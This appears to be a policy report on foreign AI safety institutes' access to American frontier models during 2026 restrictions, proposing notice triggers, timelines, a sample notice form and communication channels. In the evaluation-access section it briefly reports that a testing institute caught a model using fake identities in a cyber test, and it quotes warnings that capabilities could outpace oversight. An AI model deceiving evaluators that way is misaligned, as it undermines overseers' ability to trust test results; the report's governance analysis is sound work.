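Governments probably make many of their requests in private. The British lobbying in June and the autumn became known only because newspapers reported it, and other governments may have made approaches that nobody leaked. The published record is much fuller for Britain and South Korea than for Singapore, India or Australia. The lack of a published request is therefore weak evidence that a government does not want something, but these gaps leave a drafter with few published demands to build on.

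### What the institutes have said themselves

UK AISI had the most access to lose in 2026, and its public statements were restrained. Stan reports that its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did the lobbying to get access back. It makes sense to leave the lobbying to a minister, because the institute depends on the goodwill of American developers and works closely with CAISI, and a public complaint from its director could damage both relationships.

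On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed that access had returned, the AI Security Institute published its paper on technical best practice. The institute describes the paper as its view of the challenges facing frontier AI organisations, the practices they most urgently need, and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. This is a fairly gentle request to developers for better technical practice, which is different from asking another government for notice.

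The institute's most prominent statement of the year was a letter of 29 November from its two directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published it the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and one of its members published the exchange (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In one, the directors said that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. In the other, they said they believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the institute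 as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

The two passages that Burnham read out strengthen the case for advance notice and foreign access, although neither asks for notice or mentions access. If development is speeding up, new models will arrive closer together, and an institute that learns of each one on launch day will fall further behind.

South Korea's institute has promised to publish more of its own results and has signed memoranda with developers. This report cites no public request to the US government from it, from the Japanese, Canadian, Australian, Singaporean or Indian institutes, or from the EU AI Office. Several institutes have instead sought to cooperate with one another. In May, the AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on good evaluation practice and share research findings, and on 30 June Britain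 and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security.

### Access to models

Ministers and officials have asked for access more often than for anything else, but they have wanted different kinds. The British government wanted its institute to test models before release. South Korean and European bodies mostly wanted to use an existing model to defend their own networks.

Britain has made the clearest request on record. Starmer's government reportedly sought an exemption from the June order, and Narayan lobbied against the September request until the White House dropped it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the restored access covers unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

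Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but the time for such testing is short. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies to hold these models back from the institute. If the companies complied, the October reversal came almost three weeks too late for the institute to test the models before release. It could still study them, but only after customers and attackers had started using them.

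South Korea mainly lost defensive tools. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported that the internet security agency KISA, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing only in early June, and lost it because of the order of 12 June. These organisations wanted to keep finding flaws in their own software before somebody else did. Testing access for the Korean institute would not have met this need, because the institute does not operate a telephone network or a chip factory.

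The European Commission's demand in June that such measures not discriminate against partners also concerned users, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months negotiating to get Mythos 5. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that security leaders outside government called for the June controls to be lifted, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. Their argument is strongest where attackers can get comparable tools elsewhere, and weaker for a model whose abilities no attacker has yet, because every additional user is another possible route to theft or misuse.

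South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) has gone furthest in making this kind of access a policy aim. INSS, a research body linked to the country's intelligence service, does not test models. In a brief published in early July, it argued that access to foreign frontier models had become a key factor in national security. According to 이, it proposed that South Korea redefine AI sovereignty to include "continuity of access". Research fellow Yang Ji-su said policy should cover how to secure that continuity as well as which models to develop at home.

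Continued access is a bigger request than advance notice. A week's warning would let KISA finish a scan, save its results and set up another tool, but it would still lose the model afterward. To keep access, South Korea would need a promise that some defensive users could continue using the model during a restriction. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that the country might earn such a promise by using its strength in chip manufacturing to establish itself as a trusted partner. That would take the question beyond the institutes and into trade negotiations, where the British technology deal has already run into trouble.

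### Early word of a release

None of the institutes or governments discussed here has publicly asked to be told release dates, probably because institutes with testing access usually learn roughly when a model is coming, and those without it often have other things to ask for first. The requests on record are for broader cooperation on risk.

Japan's request is typical. In June, only about six months after adopting its AI Basic Plan, the government published a draft revision. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft calls for more cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse. The draft highlights AI-assisted cyberattacks and was written with models like Mythos in mind. A commitment to give Japan early notice of such models would fit this policy well, but the draft, as reported, does not specify what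 Japan wants to know or when.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi also called for closer cooperation at an international meeting on AI safety in France in November, but did not sign its closing document, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. Japan's general support for cooperation therefore does not mean it will agree to a specific text. Japan may find a short bilateral understanding about notices easier to accept than a wider set of international rules, though this is a guess based on a single refusal.

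Canada's government also asked for better information sharing, in its October partnership with Britain. Its reaction to the first Mythos model suggests that finance officials might need warnings too. The model led to crisis meetings of finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone could use it to attack the financial system. Jones reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it was "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

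Lead time would help an institute plan its tests and let its government tell banks, hospitals and power companies to bring forward urgent security updates. Ministers may care more about the updates than the tests. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and Burnham did not link it to any particular release. Even so, a government facing that many attacks would want to know before a more capable model reached the public.

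Operators would need to know what a new model can do as well as when it is coming. For example, a hospital could act on a warning that the model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of system, but not on a release date alone. The developer or a testing institute would have to supply the information about capabilities.

### Warning of a restriction

Governments have complained about the June order and sought exemptions from it, but they have not publicly asked for advance notice of another. Jones describes fears after June that access to the most advanced models could disappear without warning. In August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, warned that export controls on top models could return at any time and proposed that South Korea build models of its own (Nam 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

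Several things may discourage governments from asking for advance notice of restrictions. A government that asks for notice seems to accept that it will be restricted, whereas in June the British wanted an exemption and the Commission wanted equal treatment. A minister can announce that access is back, but would find it harder to promote a promise of 48 hours' warning before losing it again. It is also not obvious whom to ask, since the June order came from the Commerce Department and the September request from a White House office.

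These are reasons for ministers to avoid the subject in public, but they do not make advance notice less useful. Notice is probably also the easiest of the four things for the US government to give, because it would keep full control over the model. The main risk is that a warning might leak, or that users might rush to get as much as they could out of the model before the deadline.

Advance warning of a cut-off would help operators most. A telecoms company that relies on an American model to check its software could move the work to another model in time, and a ministry could find out which public services use the American one. An institute testing the model could save its records and decide which experiments to finish first.

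According to 이, the INSS brief pointed out that Anthropic's shutdown went further than the June order required, and concluded that the practical effect of a restriction can depend on the company's own decisions. Even if the US government had given its allies the full text of the order in advance, they would not have known that Fable 5 was about to go offline for everyone. Partners need to hear from both the government about what it is ordering and the developer about what it will switch off.

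### Reasons and evidence

In the statements cited here, no institute has publicly asked for the evidence behind an American restriction. The closest thing to a request came in June, when an official at South Korea's science ministry told Nam that the government was "currently verifying the facts and discussing possible responses", with the Office of National Security coordinating.

Refusing access without explanation can invite suspicion, as it did in September when Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that the institute had recently caught Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test, and that Anthropic had neither explained the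 exclusion nor linked it to that finding. Readers could easily suspect that the company was punishing the institute for the finding. Later news of the White House request made this much less likely, but a one-line explanation to the institute, even a confidential one, would have spared British officials from having to consider it.

Some parliamentarians have also pressed developers and their own governments for evidence. Singapore's government had to answer a parliamentary question about the June ban. In Britain, Liam Byrne asked Burnham on 30 November about an outside evaluator's evidence on how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne said the company had redacted much of that evidence. Burnham replied by describing conversations with the leading laboratories. Such questions can put a refusal on the public record, but they come too late to help an institute with immediate decisions about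 what to test.

INSS recommended that South Korea set up a national risk assessment based on a model's cyber capabilities, so that it could judge the danger for itself. The country's AI Basic Act currently uses the amount of computing power as its threshold. Seoul could compare the assessment's findings with Washington's reasons for a restriction. However, it would need access to the model to carry out the assessment, and a restriction might remove that access when the assessment was most needed.

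Some evidence will also be secret. The American executive order of 2 June provides for classified benchmarking led by the National Security Agency, as the INSS brief notes. A partner that wants reasons should therefore ask in advance for an unclassified summary, which need only be detailed enough for the partner to decide whether to patch systems, test safeguards or wait.

### What the Manchester Compact would disclose

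Burnham launched a British plan for the G20 at the same committee hearing. Britain takes over the presidency of the group of major economies for 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built around four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out these guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

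The second guardrail, on disclosure, covers what developers tell governments. The published proposal does not require governments to tell each other about a release, a restriction or the evidence behind it. If members adopted it unchanged, the British government might hear more from Anthropic about a dangerous capability, but it would have no stronger claim to hear from the White House about an order to Anthropic.

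Getting information directly from developers has some appeal for foreign governments, because they don't have to rely on the developer's home government to pass it along. Burnham has started to do this, speaking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and pressing both on what they were seeing in their own research. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the September request showed that Washington can block such sharing quite quickly.

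Independent checking might also provide early information about new models. Burnham suggested to the committee that the experts could work inside the laboratories, where they would probably learn of a new model well before its release. The developer would almost certainly insist on confidentiality, and the compact would have to settle whether the experts could tell a government anything.

The last guardrail could even support restrictions, because Burnham's aim of keeping models from bad actors is close to the reason Lutnick gave in June, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. China's membership also makes the G20 less suitable for notices between governments, since the United States is unlikely to promise China advance warning of controls aimed partly at it. A smaller group of allies would suit that promise better.

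American support for the rest is also uncertain. Butcher reports that President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and that companies recently signed a self-regulation agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But Burnham's proposal is at an early stage, and UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A government with a small institute could benefit considerably if the British agreements with developers allow UK AISI to share its findings.

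### Home-grown models as insurance

South Korea's government is also preparing in case requests to Washington fail. At a press conference on 31 August, Ha said that unequal access to leading models could create gaps between countries' capabilities, and that South Korea must keep its own ability to build frontier models. The government's national foundation model project already supports domestic models built with local technology.

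Nam reports growing questions about how well the government evaluates the project's models, what it will do with the winners and whether they can compete internationally. Ha wants to review whether the project is still viable. Lim, who favours using chips as leverage, thinks replacing the global leaders with Korean models will be extremely difficult.

A fallback model can be useful without matching the leading models, but it has to be better than the alternatives. These include Chinese open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute compared cyber capabilities and found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An organisation that has downloaded either model can keep running it whatever the US government decides. A Korean model a year behind the leading models would offer little extra protection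 unless the operator had reasons to avoid Chinese software. Those reasons may well be decisive for a power company or a defence ministry.

In June, INSS noted that the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 just after Anthropic's shutdown, and argued that the absence of one country's model can create a commercial opening for a competitor. American officials weighing a restriction also have some reason to care, since an ally that has moved its defensive work to a Chinese model may not move back.

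A national model is only a partial substitute for notice. It can keep defensive work going after a cut-off, perhaps with worse results. But the government learns almost nothing from it about what a new American model can do, which an institute needs to know if attackers may soon have something similar. A national model also takes years and a great deal of money to build, while an official can give notice in a few minutes once the governments have agreed to it. A country can sensibly want both, because without warning an operator would not have time to move its work to the fallback model.

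## Drafting the notice: trigger, timing and contents

Governments must first agree which events require a notice, how early to send it and what it must contain. Arms exporters, states with nuclear plants and health ministries have run notification systems for decades. Drafters of AI notices can borrow useful wording from all three systems and should plan for the ways each has failed.

### Licence refusals under the Wassenaar Arrangement

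The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 41 countries (as of 2015) to control exports of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A member that refuses a licence to export a listed item to a non-member tells the other members, so that the buyer can't simply get it from one of them. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set the deadline for sensitive items at 60 days after the refusal, and preferably 30. Members report other refusals in bulk twice a year. A notice about a sensitive item gives the item's number on the control list, a short description, the quantity, the intended recipient, any middlemen, the stated use and the reason for refusing.

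GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that members filed on schedule only about 36% of the time, though the Wassenaar secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete. The United States did not report a refusal until the exporter had finished or given up its appeal. Other refusals never reached the system at all, because several members, including Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences they would probably not get. The United States also failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group, a similar body for chemical and biological items. The State Department said the government had refused those licences for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons.

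A trigger that covers only formal orders would have missed the White House's September request about UK AISI, which closely resembles an informal refusal. And if the duty to notify depends on the government's reason for acting, officials can avoid the duty by giving a different reason. The trigger should therefore depend on how the government's action affects access.

The comparison with AI is limited because Wassenaar members warn fellow suppliers about a buyer, not the buyer itself. In June 2026 the countries that needed a warning were the ones losing access. Britain and South Korea are both Wassenaar members, so an American refusal to supply them falls outside the reporting rule. Licence refusals are also routine, with the European Commission counting 487 in the EU in 2024. Officials can handle that many with a standard form and a slow deadline. Restrictions on frontier models are rare,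 but they can affect every foreign user the same evening.

### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government made no announcement until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the accident, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which had 133 parties according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). A state must give notice "forthwith" when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. It must immediately give the accident's nature, time and place, then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the expected development, the weather and any protective measures. It must also keep sending updates, including on when the emergency is likely to end.

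In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur naturally. No state reported an accident. French specialists traced the likely source to an area between the Volga and the Urals, and Russia denied that its Mayak plant was responsible. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to be dangerous, so a government that knew of a leak could have argued that the Convention did not apply. Any trigger that lets the sender decide whether an event is significant allows the same argument.

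A missing notice would be harder to detect for AI than for a reactor accident. Radioactive particles can reach monitors abroad even if nobody sends a notice, but a foreign institute has no instrument that detects a powerful model running inside a company. A promise to notify quickly afterwards is reasonable for a reactor accident, which nobody can schedule. It is too weak for an export order, because a government usually chooses when a restriction begins and so can give notice beforehand.

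The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that "may constitute" an international health emergency, and must include any health measures it has taken in response. Officials ask whether the event has a serious impact, is unusual, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The state must send a notice if the answer to at least two of these four questions is yes. It then supplies details such as laboratory results, case numbers and the conditions affecting the spread.

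The 24 hours run from the assessment, so a slow assessment delays everything after it. In Britain, the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires a written rationale and sign-off from the health department within the same 24 hours. The system's best-known failure came at the end of December 2019, when WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website and from public disease-monitoring reports. WHO had to ask China for confirmation, which came on 3 January. States have since amended the regulations, and WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) attributes the changes to lessons from the pandemic.

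The regulations also contain the closest existing counterpart to a notice of restriction. A state that significantly interferes with international traffic to keep a disease out must tell WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. But even this notice comes after the state has acted, and goes to a permanent organisation whose staff can question the sender. The AI institutes have no such organisation. A notice from the US government would also reveal information about a company's unreleased product or a weakness in the government's own networks.

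### Choosing the trigger

A drafter can attach the duty to notify to five kinds of event.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release | Launches, including limited ones if the definition covers them | Models kept for internal use; most government restrictions |
| Capability threshold crossed in testing | Dangerous models before launch, including internal ones | Models that nobody has tested properly; restrictions unrelated to ability |
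| Restriction under consideration | Orders and requests, early enough to prepare | Decisions taken within hours; it also produces false alarms |
| Restriction decided | Every order, and requests if the definition covers them | The period when preparation would help most |
| Restriction lifted or changed | Full and partial returns of access | Delays in practice after the formal end |

**Planned release.** The word "release" needs a definition. According to Kelly, Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September for approved partners only. An agreement that defined release as general availability would not have required notice of that launch. Staged release is an established practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which lists it among its safeguards as a way "to prepare the external ecosystem". It would be safer to define release as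 the first access by anyone outside the developer other than testers, and to require a short update each time the developer widens access.

Publishing a model's weights calls for a separate notice. Moonshot planned to leave 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. During those days the company could still have decided against publishing or added safeguards. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and a later restriction wouldn't affect those copies.

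A release trigger does not cover internal use. A developer may use its strongest model for its own research for months before selling it, or may never sell it, and during that time someone could steal or misuse it. Some developers assess such models. The framework just quoted provides for testing the safeguards on models the company does not plan to release, taking into account how few people can use them.

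The AI Security Institute has suggested testing models at other times that a release notice would miss. These include when a model in training overtakes the previous best, and when a model later gains new tools, a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or a service that lets customers retrain it. Outside advances can also give an old model new abilities. Sending a notice for every one of these changes would overwhelm a small institute, so a drafter could limit the duty to changes that the developer considers large enough to warrant repeating its safety tests.

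**Capability threshold.** This trigger can cover internal models, but how well it does so depends on how well somebody tests them. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's advice that people should always read a cyber result alongside the computing budget used to produce it. A model might stay below the threshold in a test with a small computing budget and exceed it in a test with a larger one. The arrangement should therefore name the test, the score and the minimum computing budget. It should also borrow the word "may" from the health regulations, so that officials can't wait for certainty before giving notice.

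A threshold would probably not have predicted the June order. According to Anthropic, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5. A threshold is useful as an additional trigger between institutes that already share test results, but it is a poor substitute for notice of what a government intends to do.

A notice that a restriction is under consideration should be tied to an event that someone can date, because officials consider many restrictions they never impose. It could be sent when officials first ask a developer to delay, limit or withdraw a model, or when a draft order reaches the person who can sign it. If the official who spoke to Axios was right, the administration asked Anthropic before 9 June to pause the release of Fable 5. A notice sent then would have given allies at least three days' warning.

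Reporting before a decision is final has an American precedent. According to GAO, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security recommended in August 2002 that the United States report a licence refusal when the exporter first received official word of the "intent to deny". The State Department suggested a provisional notice that would stand until the decision was final.

The duty to give notice when a restriction is decided is the easiest to define and check, because somebody signs a letter or makes a telephone call. The definition should cover "any order or request to a developer that limits who may use, test or receive a model". Without the word "request", the arrangement would have applied to only one of the three main American interventions of 2026.

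**Restriction lifted or changed.** Governments like to announce that they have lifted a restriction, but their announcements may be piecemeal and confusing. The June order ended in stages, and some foreign users waited months longer for Mythos 5. A notice that a restriction has ended should therefore also give the date when access will return, if known.

A minimum arrangement could use three of these triggers: first outside access, any order or request that limits access, and any later change to it. Governments that trust each other more could also notify each other of measures they are considering, and institutes could add capability thresholds as triggers.

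### How much time testers need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Testers often get much less time. According to the paper, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI and the testing company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

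In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a model needs to carry out a long task, or repeat a test that failed. Charnock and colleagues argue that a longer window makes testers more likely to find hidden abilities. But a longer window also takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the launch, and the model may change so much during 20 business days that testers study a version the developer never releases.

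These examples are from 2025, and public evidence since then is thin. Anthropic has said that UK AISI was attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, which suggests a longer window for that model. The institute published its findings on the original Mythos six days after the announcement, but it may have had the model for some time before that. In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He replied that the British government does not give a "running commentary" on models under test (Hansard).

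New models arrive quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, released Mythos 5 on 9 June and launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, leaving gaps of roughly two months and then 12 weeks. Twenty business days is four weeks, a third of the longer gap, so an institute could keep up if it followed only one developer. But Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both came out around the start of September, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on the 22nd. To give each of these five models 20 business days before launch, an institute would have had to test several at once for most of August and September.

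Few institutes have the staff to examine every model closely, and UK AISI warns that the most informative tests may be expensive. Most institutes will have to choose which models to examine, and they can choose sensibly only if they know what else is coming. A rough early notice is therefore useful even when the developer has not set a release date.

The American review limits how long a partner institute can have to review a model. The executive order of 2 June provides for 30 days of early US access, which include 20 to 22 weekdays. A partner would get its full 20 business days only if it received the model at almost the same time as the Americans. If the US review came first and took two weeks, the partner would have about 11 business days left. If the White House wants to go first, it could still leave its partners enough time by starting earlier or letting the two reviews overlap.

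A workable rule for releases would have two stages. About six weeks ahead, the partner institute would get a provisional notice with the expected month and the areas in which the developer expects the model to be strongest, so that it can reserve staff and computing power. The firm notice would follow 20 business days before first outside access, with the date and the version to be tested. Developers will sometimes miss both dates, because training runs overrun and competitors launch early. The rule should require a prompt correction when a date changes, but not treat the change as a breach.

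### How much warning a restriction allows

Restrictions can't follow the same timetable as releases. If a government believes that a foreign intelligence service is using a model, giving partners two days' notice before restricting access leaves that service time to get as much out of the model as it can. Each ministry that receives the notice also adds to the risk of a leak. If an arrangement required 48 hours' notice in every case, a government would probably either refuse to sign it or break it in the first emergency.

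A better rule would tie the partner's notice to the developer's. The home government would normally give partners 48 hours' notice, and would never tell them later than it tells the company. If it gave less, it would explain why in the notice. In June this rule would have given allies about 90 minutes at most, too little time to move much work to another model. It would still have spared the South Korean science ministry two days of trying to establish the facts through Anthropic.

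Notice of a measure still under consideration is more useful to the recipient than notice of a decided one, even though the measure may never happen. Suppose an unprepared cut-off would cost a telecoms company £200,000, and a £20,000 fallback would prevent the whole loss. Preparing the fallback is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cut-off is above 10%, because the expected saving then exceeds £20,000. Notice of a decided measure removes the uncertainty, but if it arrives 90 minutes ahead, the company can no longer avoid most of the loss.

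A warning is also much harder for a government to give. Officials may still be arguing among themselves, and the developer may not know that they are considering anything. A leak could move share prices or make those involved less willing to compromise. Allies will use the time to lobby against the measure, as the British reportedly did over the weekend after the June order, and some officials in Washington will see that as a good reason to keep quiet. There may also be no obvious point at which to send a warning. The June letter did not go through interagency review, so an official responsible for allies might have heard of it no earlier than the public did.

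Given these difficulties, the notice should be very short. The sender could name the developer, state that a measure affecting foreign access is possible within 14 days, and send the notice to a few named people. It would lapse after 14 days unless renewed. This has a precedent in medicines regulation, where regulators already exchange advance notice of some decisions under confidentiality agreements. Recipients would have to accept false alarms without complaint, because a sender who is criticised for one will wait longer next time.

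### Filling in the form

The nuclear convention calls for information "as then available to the notifying State Party". A drafter should copy that principle, which lets an official send an incomplete notice at once and fill the gaps later. A standard form makes the gaps visible. When Wassenaar members moved from paper to an electronic system with compulsory fields, GAO expected their reports to become easier to compare.

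The model field has to be exact because a government can treat related models differently, as the US government did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for four days at the end of June. The form should give the model's version, how users access it, whether its weights are public, and which related models are unaffected.

The notice should describe the measure in two fields, one for what the government requires and one for what the developer will do to comply, because the two can differ as much as they did in June.

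The field for people affected should specify whether a measure applies based on nationality or location, and how it treats the partner country's citizens who work for the developer.

The form should give start times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), because Friday evening in Washington is Saturday morning in Seoul. If the measure has no known end date, the form should give a date by which the government will review it.

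A partner needs to know the legal basis to work out what it can do next. If there is a licence requirement, somebody can usually apply for a licence, while a request has no legal force and a telephone call may be enough to end it. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description of the order, which cited only "national security authorities". Foreign lawyers can't assess an order like that without the section numbers.

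The notice works best if it gives the reason at several levels of detail. Every recipient would get a category, such as a bypass of safeguards, a dangerous capability, unpatched domestic systems, or theft and diversion, followed by a short unclassified summary. Recipients with the right clearance could ask for the technical evidence. The sender should have to mark one reason as the main one. When officials gave competing reasons in June, a form like this would have made someone choose one or admit that there were several.

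The notice should have a separate line for tester exemptions, since officials drafting an urgent order can easily forget them. That line should state whether partner institutes may continue testing, start new tests, or only keep their existing records.

The sample notice below is for an invented model, Tern 4, from an invented American developer, Larkfield. It covers a measure that has been decided but is not yet in force.

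| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and status | 2027-04. First notice. Measure decided, not yet in force |
| Sent | Tuesday 9 March 2027, 15:00 UTC |
| Model | Larkfield Tern 4, online since 2 March; weights not public. Tern 4 Mini and earlier models unaffected |
| What the government requires | Larkfield needs a licence to give anyone outside the United States access to Tern 4 |
| What the developer will do | Close all accounts registered outside the United States. Domestic service continues |
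| Who is affected | All users outside the United States, whatever their nationality. Foreign nationals inside the country, including Larkfield staff, keep access |
| Start | Thursday 11 March 2027, 15:00 UTC |
| Expected end | Not known. Government will review the measure by 25 March |
| Legal basis | Export licence requirement, by letter to the developer; section numbers attached. Licence applications accepted |
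| Main reason | Bypass of safeguards |
| Unclassified summary | Testers found a way past the filter that blocks attack code for industrial control systems. No known use outside the tests. Larkfield is training a new filter |
| Further evidence | Technical report available on request to cleared recipients |
| Suggested precautions | Operators of industrial control systems should install outstanding security updates before 11 March |
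| Exemptions for testers | Partner institutes named in the arrangement may continue testing through their existing accounts. No new accounts |
| Handling | For the receiving institute and its government only until the start time. Ask the sender before passing it further |
| Next update | By Wednesday 10 March, 15:00 UTC, even if nothing has changed |
| Contact | Duty officer, by telephone at any hour; number and deputy listed in the arrangement |

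The line for precautions comes from the nuclear convention, which requires a state to report protective measures it has taken or planned. It may be the most useful line for people outside the institutes, since a power company can install updates without seeing Tern 4. The round-the-clock contact, a duty officer, also comes from the convention. Which office should employ the officer depends on who has authority over the restriction, and the arrangement has to name that office in advance.

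In an emergency, the sender could fill in only the model, the requirement, the start time and the contact, mark the rest "to follow", and complete it within 24 hours. The same form can be used for a planned release, with the launch plan replacing the government's requirement and an offer of testing access replacing the exemptions. The sender should fill in the testing access line even if it is offering none, so that the institute knows immediately whether it will have a model to test.

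## Choosing the parties and the channel

A notice form is useful only if the office that makes the decision fills it in, and in 2026 that office was never an institute. The Commerce Secretary signed the June order, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, made the September request. Even with a secure line to every other institute, CAISI could have shared only what those offices had told it and allowed it to pass on.

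More offices are now involved, and the next restriction could come from any of them. The White House finalised its unpublished testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. President Trump's new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Straits Times reported.

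The arrangement therefore has to bind the offices that decide whether to restrict a model. A duty officer in the Commerce Department would have known about the June order but perhaps not the September request, and one in the cyber director's office might have missed the June order. The best place for the American duty officer is probably the National Security Council, which coordinates departments for the president. Every office able to restrict a model would have to tell that officer no later than it tells the developer.

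CAISI could still explain which version a restriction covers, what testers found and whether a partner's own tests may continue. But partners shouldn't count on friendly staff at CAISI for an informal warning. That might work once or twice before somebody lost their job over it, and a partner could never tell whether silence meant that no restriction was coming or that their contact was away.

### Five possible channels

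| Channel | Speed | Reach | Risk of leaks | Dependence on one government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements between institutes | Fast once the home institute knows | One partner per agreement | Lowest, and easiest to trace | High; the home government can stop the flow |
| One institute as a hub | Slower by one step | Every institute the hub serves | Moderate; the hub holds everything | Highest; both the home government and the hub's government can stop it |
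| Bulletin to the whole International Network | Quick to send, slow to approve | All ten members | Highest | High for content, but no partner relies on another to pass it on |
| Channel between governments, with institutes attached | Fast between capitals; slower to reach testers | Any government that joins | Moderate; more officials see each notice | High, but the deciding office takes part |
| Copy sent by the developer | Fastest once the developer knows | Partners that have an agreement with the developer | Low to moderate | Lower for releases; high for restrictions |

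**Bilateral agreements.** Nine agreements between the United States and the Network's other members would cover most of the need, because nearly all notices of restrictions would come from Washington. Connecting every pair of the ten members would take 45. Each agreement could fit the partner's laws and skills, and after a leak the sender would have few people to suspect. But partners with little to offer would get worse terms or none.

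Britain is the obvious candidate for a hub because it coordinates the Network and, according to Bloomberg as cited by Stan, has the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. But in September the White House wanted to keep new models from Britain, so a hub in London could have stopped receiving information just when the other institutes needed it. A hub suits test methods and finished results, which are still useful a week later.

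A bulletin to the whole Network treats its members equally, but the sender would have to leave out anything it wouldn't share with the least trusted member. If each of nine recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking a notice, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. A bulletin works better once a measure has taken effect and no longer needs to be kept secret.

In a channel between governments, the deciding office sends the notice to a duty officer in each partner government, who passes it at once to the institute and the national cybersecurity agency. This handoff is the weak point, because a notice that reaches a foreign ministry on a Friday night may stay there until Monday. The agreement should therefore list the institute as a direct recipient.

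Governments can already form a group like this. On 15 November the US State Department released the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States, Japan, Britain and seven other countries promised to protect sensitive technologies in AI supply chains (Jiji Press, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026)). As reported, the declaration does not cover notices, but its signatories would be sensible governments to ask.

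A developer knows its release plans before any government does, and only the developer can say what it will switch off to comply with an order. But it can't be the only source of warning, because a company that withholds a model at its government's request will probably withhold the warning too if the government asks. Kelly counted the September hold as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

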